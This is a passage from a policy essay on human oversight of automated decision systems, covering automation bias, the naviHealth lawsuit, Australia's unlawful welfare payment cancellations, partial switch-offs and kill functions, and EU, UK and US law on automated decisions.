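AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These results make it less plausible that overrides were rare because staff agreed with the categories. They don't show how many judgements the system displaced, since nobody recorded which category clerks would have chosen alone. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use, and the government abandoned it in 2019.

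The allegations against naviHealth, an American company that manages care after hospital stays, are more serious. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US seller of private Medicare plans for older people, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's model, nH Predict, projects how long a patient will need rehabilitation. The health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Patients and their families then sued. According to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, their complaint cites STAT and alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the model, regardless of whether patients needed more care. Some plaintiffs say they had to pay up to $70,000 themselves to continue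 their care.

A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgement. On a projected stay of 20 days, it is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average across patients, an employee could give one patient five extra days, but only by taking five days from others. Neither version of the goal would forbid an override, so the employer could truthfully write in its rules that staff were free to depart from the model.

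UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide. This is compatible with the reported target, because the rules can allow employees to depart from the tool's result even if doing so puts their jobs at risk. The key dispute is therefore over how managers treated employees who missed the target, and no court has ruled on it.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the AI tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These records could be much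 better evidence than the press accounts.

In May the court reset the timetable for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing about a new defence that would limit courts' power to question rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs' reply, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), objects that the deadline for adding the defence had passed more than a year earlier.

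### Why people follow results they doubt

Employees may follow a wrong result without being fooled by it. Let *q* be an employee's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong in a case with two possible results. Let *F* be the personal cost of having followed a wrong result, *O* the personal cost of having overridden a right one, and *t* the trouble of overriding at all. The employee comes out ahead by overriding only if

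*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *O* + *t*

which is the same as *q* > (*O* + *t*) / (*F* + *O*). If both mistakes cost 1 and overriding is no trouble, the employee should override whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override costs 4, because the employee's name is on it, the threshold rises to 80%. Paperwork worth 0.5 raises it to 90%. An employee who is 85% sure that the system is wrong then has good reason to leave the result alone.

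Soft stops often add to *t* by requiring a reason only when someone disagrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. An office could make the effort more even by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of agreements, though this would take more time.

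Short deadlines also leave less time for checking. In the pathology study, the model displaced a right answer 19 times in 280 both with and without a ten-second limit. But under time pressure the experts moved further towards the model's estimates, and their average error in the displaced cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. With so few displaced cases, the increase in error is a tentative finding. The study also tested a countdown rather than a heavy workload, which could still make displacement more frequent.

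Targets and blame act mainly on *O*. A manager who praises staff for matching the algorithm, or investigates only the overrides that go wrong, makes disagreement risky even for staff with excellent judgement. The bail judges who seemed to escape some blame by following lenient recommendations had a similar incentive. Training does not remove this incentive, because people in this position already suspect that the result is wrong, so their managers would have to change how they treat mistakes.

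### Loss of skill

In the cases discussed so far, the person could still have made the right decision alone. Long use of a system might also erode that ability. Fewer cases would then count as displacement, but people would be worse at taking over from the system.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help find adenomas. A trial then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without the AI. Among 1,443 patients examined without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of those seen in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of those seen in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network gives an uncertainty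 range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

If the fall is real, unaided doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients. But the study randomised only which patients got the AI after its introduction, not which doctors were exposed to it, and it had no comparison centres without AI. Other changes over those months, such as in workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed to the fall, and adjusting for age and sex removes only part of that problem.

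The Hospitalist reports that the decrease was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, regardless of its equipment.

The design also can't separate lost skill from reduced effort. Doctors used to the AI's help may search less carefully without it, and might recover within a day if reminded. Three months is a rather short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so reduced effort seems at least as likely. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to switch the AI off, because lost skill requires retraining and reduced effort perhaps only a reminder.

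By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from AI-assisted colonoscopy over time. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then have them all examine patients without it.

### Should people supervise software they can't supervise well?

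The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about 30 minutes on a display where almost nothing changes. In philosophical work published in 2019, this kind of finding became the basis for a rule about when to use decision software. According to that work, people check a system less as it becomes more reliable, and training does little to prevent this. A human supervisor is therefore least useful when the software is good but still makes serious errors. The resulting rule is that, in high-stakes decisions, software should take over a task only if it is clearly better at it than a skilled person.

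On this argument, an organisation can avoid the problem in two ways. It can split a decision into parts, give the software only the parts it clearly does better than people, and leave people with absorbing work. It can also use a tool so visibly flawed that people stay alert, provided the tool gives them information they lack. However, that tool may later improve just enough for people to stop checking it.

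The main premise has some support. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the help they received was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The claim that training hardly matters is less well supported, given the cadets' results.

An advisory tool can reduce errors even when it is less accurate than the person using it. Suppose a person alone gets 10 of 100 cases wrong and a tool alone gets 15 wrong. With the tool's advice, the person corrects five of the ten mistakes, but the tool displaces three right judgements. The total falls to eight errors, fewer than either would make alone. If the tool displaced six right judgements instead, there would be 11 errors, more than the person would make without it. Whether to use an advisory tool therefore depends on whether it corrects more wrong judgements than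 it displaces right ones. An office can measure this in a sample of cases by recording people's own answers before they see the tool's advice.

The rule also gives too little protection against rare errors by good software. A triage system might be clearly better than nurses on average, and even within every group the form can identify, but still be wrong about the man with slurred speech. Splitting the work doesn't help, because nothing on the form separates him from other patients with headaches. The 2019 argument would effectively bar people from interfering with the software's share of the work, much as Australia barred its aged care assessors from changing a funding level.

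It is more convincing as an argument against making people recheck everything. A nurse who has to approve 200 ratings a day, nearly all of them right, will probably stop reading them properly. But the nurse who rang the man with the headache noticed something on the phone that the software had no way of receiving. She was not monitoring the software, and she needed only the power to change his level.

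## How can part of a running system be switched off?

When the software gets a whole kind of case wrong, staff need to switch off that part of its work, because the power to change one patient's level is not enough. In Australia, a government department took almost ten months to switch off a single welfare penalty, and it had to switch off several related penalties over the following year.

### From "must" to "may"

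The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises jobseekers who don't do the tasks their payment depends on, such as attending appointments and applying for work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the heavier penalties. A jobseeker enters the "Penalty Zone" after building up five demerits if Services Australia considers them capable of doing the tasks. There, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second two. The third cancels the payment, so the person gets nothing for four weeks and then has to reapply.

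The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how these cancellations worked. A Services Australia officer decided whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse for the failure. If not, the officer recorded the failure, and the software immediately cancelled the payment. At first this matched the law, under which the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty.

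On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", so officers had to ask whether cancelling the payment was the right response even when the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. The government gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But the software had no step for this question, officers didn't consider it, and recording the failure still cancelled the payment.

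DEWR saw the amendment as supporting what staff already did, so it planned no process changes. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that existing processes would stay the same, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

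The software unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times between the amendment and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. (The figure of 9,642 in some accounts mistakenly includes a footnote mark, 2.) According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up an average of 16% of the people using the employment service.

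### When to stop

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. Its secretary, the department's most senior official, paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted in September, but concluded that it knew enough to act by March and that, by waiting, it had passed the risk to jobseekers.

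In the reply included in DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), the secretary blames the slow legal advice on the system's "convoluted design", with its many decision points, decision-makers and IT systems, and says that advice based on all the relevant facts did not arrive until July.

That may be true, but a pause needs less evidence when a mistaken pause would do less harm. The compensation that DEWR later recommended averaged about A$1,440 a person, and its minimum was the income support that the person had lost. The software made about 37 of these cancellations a month, so a month's pause would have cost roughly A$53,000 in payments, plus some loss of deterrence, even if every cancellation had turned out to be lawful. The cancellations, however, took income from people whose payment was already below the poverty line.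 DEWR should therefore probably have paused them as soon as the lawyers raised a credible doubt. At the average rate, this would have prevented about 350 cancellations.

An office can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on a trigger beforehand. Suppose the clinic's software sorts 200 patients over 75 each week and normally gets 1.5% of them wrong, or three a week. If the clinic stopped using the software for this group whenever staff found three errors in a week, it would stop in more than half of ordinary weeks. With a trigger of eight errors, it would stop in only about 1% of ordinary weeks, but if the error rate rose to 6%, it would still stop within the first week about nine times out of ten.

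This works only if somebody checks enough results to find the errors. The clinic would need a separate trigger for severe mistakes, because it shouldn't wait for eight missed strokes. A legal fault like Australia's needs a third trigger, since one good argument that a power is unlawful applies to every case.

### Other routes to the same result

The July 2024 pause covered cancellations for repeated failures, under section 42AF(2) of the social security law. A different provision, section 42AM, allows DEWR to cancel a suspended payment if the recipient doesn't "reconnect" with employment services within four weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that, after the July pause, the software wrongly cancelled 45 more people's payments under section 42AM. DEWR paused that provision on 24 September 2024.

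The second route was also much larger. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, reports more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause, whereas the route that DEWR closed first had produced about 440 a year. Many of the 80,000 may no longer have needed the payments, because DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* says that a large majority of people who didn't reconnect reported having a job three months later. But even a small minority of 80,000 would be far more people than the original 964.

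Over the next ten months, DEWR paused other penalties too:

| Penalty | Section | Paused | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for repeated failures | 42AF(2) | 4 July 2024 | Paused |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 42AM | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation or waiting period for leaving a job or losing it through misconduct | 42AH | 5 March 2025 | Paused |
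| Reduced payment for repeated failures | 42AF(2) | 6 March 2025 | Paused |
| Suspension for refusing a suitable job | 42AG(1)(a) | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing a suitable job | 42AG(1)(b) | 5 July 2025 | Paused |

Suspensions for ordinary failures, such as missing an appointment, were not on the list. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) explains that a suspension generally lasts until the person reconnects. Someone who never reconnected would therefore have gone without money during the pause too, but wouldn't have had to reapply.

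DEWR chose what to switch off by checking each provision for legal faults. This kept lawful parts of the framework running, but it left other ways for a person to lose the same payment. An office that wants to prevent a particular harm should start by listing everything that can cause it. If the clinic wants no child sorted by software, switching off triage for patients under 18 would miss a baby whose mother describes the baby's fever on a form under her own name, or a child transferred from another branch with an urgency level already in the file.

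### What decides instead

When DEWR stopped cancelling payments, people kept receiving them, so nobody had to make a decision in the software's place. Most systems have no fallback this easy. A clinic that turns off its patient-sorting software still has to see patients in some order, and Arkansas could no longer enrol people for home care when a judge barred its formula.

Suppose an office's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, and the office gives 6% of them to staff because the software does badly on one type of claim. Staff then have 600 extra cases a day. At 12 minutes each, these take 120 hours. If each person can do six hours of casework a day, the office needs 20 people to handle the extra cases.

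Now suppose it has only 15 people, or 90 hours. They can decide 450 cases a day, so the other 150 join a queue:

| Working days after the switch-off | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | A third of a day |
| 5 | 750 | 1.7 days |
| 20 | 3,000 | 6.7 days |
| 60 | 9,000 | 20 days |

Because the office has only three-quarters of the staff it needs, the wait for a decision keeps growing for as long as the shortage lasts. If the office hires five more people on day 20, the queue stops growing, but 3,000 cases are still in it. To clear them in another 20 days, staff would have to decide 750 cases a day, which takes 25 people. Even without a backlog, exactly 20 people is too few in practice, because nobody can make up the work when a colleague is ill.

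If the office can't find more staff, it could withdraw only the worst 4.5% of decisions, which would fit the 90 hours exactly. It could also cut the time per case from 12 minutes to nine, but hurried staff may make as many errors as the software did. The earlier division rule included the cost of a person's time but not the delay when nobody is free. When there is a queue, the harm from waiting also has to count against giving a case to a person. Even if a person would decide a claim better today, the software's answer now may be better than the person's answer in four weeks.

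The office bears most of the cost of a queue if existing payments continue until someone reviews them. New applicants who get nothing until someone decides bear the cost themselves, which gives the office less reason to hurry.

### Making sure the switch works

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it applied the pause by hand instead of through the software. This has a weakness, because staff have to keep stopping actions the system would otherwise take. More than a year after the first pause, DEWR was still strengthening its checks with Services Australia that the pauses were in effect.

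But changing the software could have been worse. In August 2023 DEWR had fixed two faults that kept 1,165 jobseekers in the Penalty Zone for too long. The fix accidentally created another fault, which kept 73 people there after a demerit was removed. An independent review by the consultancy Deloitte later found the software increasingly unstable. By October 2025, DEWR was making only essential changes to it.

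In the 2023 repair, DEWR added what it calls a "hard exit" from the Penalty Zone after 91 days. This is worth copying because a simple limit can contain the damage from faults in more complicated rules, including faults nobody has found yet.

The people running the system and those subject to it also need to know what is off. DEWR did not publicly announce the pause when it began in July 2024. Seven months later, on 7 February 2025, Services Australia was still sending a letter warning that the next failure could lead to cancellation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. DEWR's guidelines for employment service providers, the outside organisations that manage jobseekers, didn't mention the pause until about June 2025.

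Sample cases can catch many of these problems before a switch-off. DEWR could have put a few invented jobseekers through a copy of the system:

- One has a third failure in the Penalty Zone and no excuse. The payment should continue.
- One has a suspended payment and hasn't reconnected after four weeks. If the payment stops for good, there is another route to cancellation.
- One has two failures in the Penalty Zone. The letter should not threaten a penalty that is no longer in use.
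- One has found a job and asked to leave the payment. This cancellation should still go through, because the pause isn't meant to affect it.

Somebody has to work out the right answers from the law or the clinic's medical standards, not from the software's specification. DEWR's usual tests compared its software with the department's business rules, so they were unlikely to reveal that the rules hadn't been updated when the law changed. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) says Deloitte checked whether the coded rules could be traced back to law and policy. But Deloitte didn't examine Services Australia's systems or human decisions, and each of the 985 cancellations had depended on both agencies.

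### Cases already in the system

A switch-off doesn't undo results the software has already produced. If the clinic switches off the software's triage for patients over 75 at noon, that morning's patients still have their appointments, and some may be booked for next week when they should be seen today. A nurse has to go through those bookings, starting with the lowest urgency levels, because any missed emergency would be there.

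Australia was slow to deal with earlier decisions. DEWR began contacting the 964 people on 5 June 2025, 11 months after the pause. By 1 December it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80. It compensated only those whose payments it thought would have continued if officers had used their discretion lawfully.

DEWR's approach has some logic, since the error may have left people no worse off if an officer would have cancelled their payments anyway. But nobody had asked at the time whether an officer would have done so, and the relevant facts were up to three years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the approach unfair, partly because people who disagreed had to supply old information to correct the agencies' own mistake. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

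Cases also build up while a system is off. Before the October 2026 restart, DEWR removed all recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions. If it had kept the failures on record, people could have faced penalties for them on the day the system restarted. Clearing the records probably excused some people who had no good reason for their failures, but it was much safer than letting the software act on two years of doubtful records.

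### Aircraft and trading

Airlines make many of these decisions before anything breaks. A *minimum equipment list* sets out which items on an aircraft may be out of order when it departs, and under what conditions. The regulator approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own list, which must be at least as strict. For each item, the list gives the number installed, the number that must work, any steps the crew or mechanics have to take, and a deadline for the repair. Under US rules, the standard deadlines are three, ten or 120 days, though an entry can set its own. A typical entry lets an airliner leave without working weather radar if the forecast shows no thunderstorms on the route. An aircraft can't depart with a broken item that is necessary for safe flight and isn't on the list.

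The clinic could write a similar list:

| Part switched off | Staff needed | First step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage for patients over 75 | One nurse | Recheck that day's bookings for the group | 30 days |
| Booking | One receptionist | Copy existing appointments to the paper diary | 3 days |
| All triage | Two nurses | Switch off booking too, since it depends on the urgency level | 1 day |

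Such a list is hardest to use when several things fail together. A clinic can withdraw triage for patients over 75, but it can't also withdraw it for patients with chest pain if both entries rely on its only nurse. Airlines have the same difficulty, which is one reason a captain may refuse an aircraft that their list would allow.

Shutdowns have to happen much faster in financial trading. Since January 2018, an EU regulation (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589) has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that record, it couldn't cancel only the orders from one faulty algorithm. Its compliance staff must have access to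 the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

Firms need the option to stop the whole system, as a failure at the American firm Knight Capital showed in August 2012. Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth was still running old code that sent out orders without stopping. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but those servers then began running the old code too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

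Like the 737 MAX's cutout switches, a kill function stops a process without undoing what it has already done, so completed trades stand. If an algorithm has bought shares and was about to sell others to balance the risk, cancelling its orders leaves the firm with the purchase but not the balancing sale. The EU rules therefore also require firms to have other arrangements for managing their outstanding orders and positions.

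A minimum equipment list suits known faults that people can discuss before departure. Unknown faults that cost more every second are better handled by a kill function. A welfare agency usually has enough time to use a list like the airline's, and the repair deadline would be especially useful, as Australia's first pause has now lasted 29 months. When an airline misses a repair deadline, the aircraft stops flying. A deadline would also give an agency a reason to make repairs, but missing it should not automatically switch the faulty part back on.

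### Algorithmic resignation

An organisation can also build switch-offs into the software, so that nobody has to notice a problem first. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, call this *algorithmic resignation*, the deliberate withdrawal or limitation of AI help in certain situations in favour of unaided human decisions. They suggest three kinds of grounds. First, the case may be unlike the system's training data, or the system may be too uncertain. Second, the help may suit some users better than others, such as junior doctors more than senior ones. Third, the organisation may have a general policy, as when a law firm allows a chatbot for internal research but not for dealing with clients.

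Resignation can be complete, with the software showing no result, or mild, with the software showing a warning or a reminder of the organisation's policy. It is broader than partial disablement because a warning doesn't switch anything off. It also differs from deferral, which leaves open whether the person sees the software's result.

Hiding the result is probably much safer than adding a warning. In the eye-tracking study of radiologists, wrong AI output changed where they looked, and a note about uncertainty might come too late to reverse that. But if the software normally shows a result and withholds it only for unusual cases, doctors will soon learn that a missing result means an unusual case. This could be useful because it encourages a closer look, though their judgement is then not fully independent of the software.

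The weakest part of the proposal is switching the system on or off for particular users. Bhatt and Sargeant would let an organisation take the system away from people who underestimate their own abilities and force it on people who overestimate them. The organisation would have to know which people belong in each group, and even the large study of bail judges couldn't reliably identify the skilled ones. Rules about types of case are easier to justify, because an office can test them by pooling results from all its staff.

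As described earlier, resignation based on uncertainty fails when a model is confident but wrong. It also would not have helped in Australia, where the software was following its rules exactly. It might have helped there to block every payment cancellation until an officer recorded why it was appropriate, because somebody would then have had to consider the question that Parliament had added.

DEWR has now added a small step of this kind for job refusals. Before a provider can suspend a payment, it has to declare that it is satisfied the jobseeker refused suitable work. This is better than automatic suspension, although if the declaration takes only one click, providers can easily get into the habit of making it without checking.

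### Switching it back on

DEWR required a clear demonstration that the process complied with the law before any restart. In August 2026 its new secretary announced a restart in stages (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). Two penalties resumed on 26 October, after DEWR corrected the software's count of the four weeks people had to reconnect. The software had been starting the count too early, which gave people two days too few. Provider staff also had to complete new training before they could use the compliance functions.

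DEWR expects the other penalties to return in early 2027. They have taken longer because they need people to make decisions that the software used to make. Duggan told a Senate committee that these parts need "more substantive changes to IT systems, procedures and training for human decision makers", according to the Shepparton News. The government has set aside A$44 million for repairs, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). DEWR has to add a decision step that its process never had, in a system where earlier repairs caused new faults. The number of cases can't be the main obstacle for the original penalty, since 37 cancellations a month would occupy very few officers.

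Welfare groups urged the government not to restart the penalties, citing unresolved legal concerns and inadequate safeguards (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026). The Antipoverty Centre and other members of DEWR's own reference group also doubted that the two agencies could handle more phone calls. This matters because someone who can't get through may miss the deadline for reconnecting.

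It is too early to know how the restart has gone. Jobseekers have five business days to respond to a failure, then four weeks to reconnect after a suspension. Because all earlier failures were wiped, the first cancellations could not have come before around the end of November.

DEWR's stages follow the sections of the law, so the first stage includes the route that produced more than 80,000 cancellations a year, while the route that produced about 440 is left until 2027. This order makes sense if the larger route was easier to repair. But a cautious restart would also limit how many people a mistake could affect, for example by beginning in one region. The EU trading rules take this approach by requiring firms, before a new algorithm goes live, to limit the number of financial instruments and venues it trades on, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions.

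*Staged enabling* means switching a system on for a small share of cases and expanding only if the results are good enough. When the clinic brings back triage for patients over 75, a nurse could check each result for the first 200 patients before it takes effect. If she finds no serious errors, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1.5%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, she would have to check about 3,000 patients and find no serious errors.

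Two hundred checks may be enough for sore throats, but 1.5% is far too high for missed strokes. The clinic should therefore keep sending patients with possible stroke symptoms to a nurse and use the software for the rest.

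## What does the law require?

If the clinic has a nurse handle possible strokes and uses its software for everyone else, it will probably do so by choice, not because the law requires it. The main European, British and American rules on automated decisions require some way for a person to change or make the decision in a single case, and the EU's AI Act also requires a way to stop the whole system. None of them expressly requires a way to stop only part of a system. Several do impose partial disablement themselves, by forbidding software to make certain kinds of decision alone.

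### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that decides on public benefits, credit or job applications, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a supplier must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
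- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The fourth power is an override and the fifth is a full disablement. A partial disablement falls between them. A supplier that offered only an override for single cases and one stop button would probably comply, though a clinic could argue that "every patient under 18" is a particular situation, or that switching off booking counts as intervening in the system's operation. The supplier's duty to provide these powers also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

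Reaching a "safe state" could require more than stopping the system. The 737 MAX's cutout switches halted MCAS but left the aircraft in a dangerous position, and a clinic that stops its software mid-morning is not in a safe state if nobody reads the forms that keep arriving. However, the Act doesn't require a staffed fallback. It mentions backup plans as an option for suppliers and lets customers organise their own resources.

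Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, also sets out duties for organisations that use a high-risk system. These organisations must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must report this and suspend its use. "Reason to consider" is a fairly low threshold, so under a similar rule Australia's employment department would have struggled to justify waiting almost ten months for final legal advice.

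The supplier's instructions can create a partial disablement. They must state the system's intended purpose and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. If the supplier limits its triage software to adults, the clinic must keep children off it from the first day. If the clinic instead later finds that the software performs poorly for children, the only step the Act specifies is suspending "that system". A regulator might well accept a narrower suspension, but the clinic can't be sure of this from the wording.

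### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did so. The regulation's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| High-risk system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
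| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |

A private lender that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 may never have to meet Article 14, as long as nobody significantly changes the software's design. That gives the supplier a reason to avoid such changes, perhaps including one that would let customers switch off parts of the software.

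The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules people have written, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output. Such software can be just as rigid as AI. For example, the system that cancelled Australian jobseekers' payments applied fixed rules.

### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They found no explanation in the drafting history for why the Act names only this bias. Overseers can also be too suspicious of good results, but the Act does not require that they be made aware of this tendency.

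Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The supplier must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias appears in the customer's office, where workload and management affect it. A supplier could put a clear warning in its manual and still have no influence over a manager who praises staff for agreeing with the software.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer showed automation bias, a regulator needs to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does. The paper suggests that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on the bias. This would help, because awareness alone is a modest goal. Even the doctors in Pakistan, who had trained in evaluating AI output, scored lower when the AI's advice was wrong.

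### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

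Article 22 of the GDPR provides for an override in one case, but the affected person has to ask for it. The article doesn't require a way to stop all or part of a system. Under Article 58, a data protection authority can limit or ban the processing of personal data, which could stop part of a system, but the regulation gives no such power to the staff of the office using the system.

Article 22 no longer applies to a decision if a person is meaningfully involved in it. An employer could therefore escape Article 22 by adding a reviewer to its hiring software, which gives it a motive to add one who does very little. By contrast, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status under the AI Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026). The guidelines are not binding,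 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. The Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, records that the ruling applies even if a person takes the final decision.

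The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to give the applicant an explanation it might not have, while SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would have no duty to provide it. The judgment does not ban credit scores, since one of the exceptions may still apply.

Under this reasoning, a result that is formally advisory can legally be the decision. The override rate is therefore relevant evidence, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused nearly everyone with a low score. But a low override rate can also come from careful checking, so to show that its staff really decide, an organisation will need records of how they reached their decisions.

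The judgment also affects software that only selects people for investigation. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if people then assess the selected cases with "meaningful human intervention". In August 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply, the authority urgently asked the Dutch tax office for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

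### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22, which generally restricted significant decisions made by software alone, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most such decisions without a person, provided that they have a lawful basis and tell people about the decision. They must still let people comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

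The restriction still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health data. An organisation can leave these decisions entirely to software only with explicit consent, or on grounds of substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. A British lender therefore has much more freedom to automate loan refusals than a British clinic has to automate triage.

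The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful, so a future government could set a demanding standard or approve a weak one.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said in guidance written before the Act that reviewers must have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must also weigh up the recommendation and consider other relevant factors instead of applying it routinely.

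### Health insurance in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has rules for particular fields. Under federal rules in force since January 2024, private Medicare plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case.

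The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use one to predict how long a patient will need rehabilitation, but may not end the patient's care on that prediction alone. Ending care that way is close to what patients' families accuse naviHealth of doing, although they sued before the rule took effect. The rule covers who must review a refusal and on what basis. It doesn't address a manager who sets staff a goal of staying within 1% of the prediction, so a plan could have a qualified reviewer for every case and still punish reviewers who disagree with the prediction.

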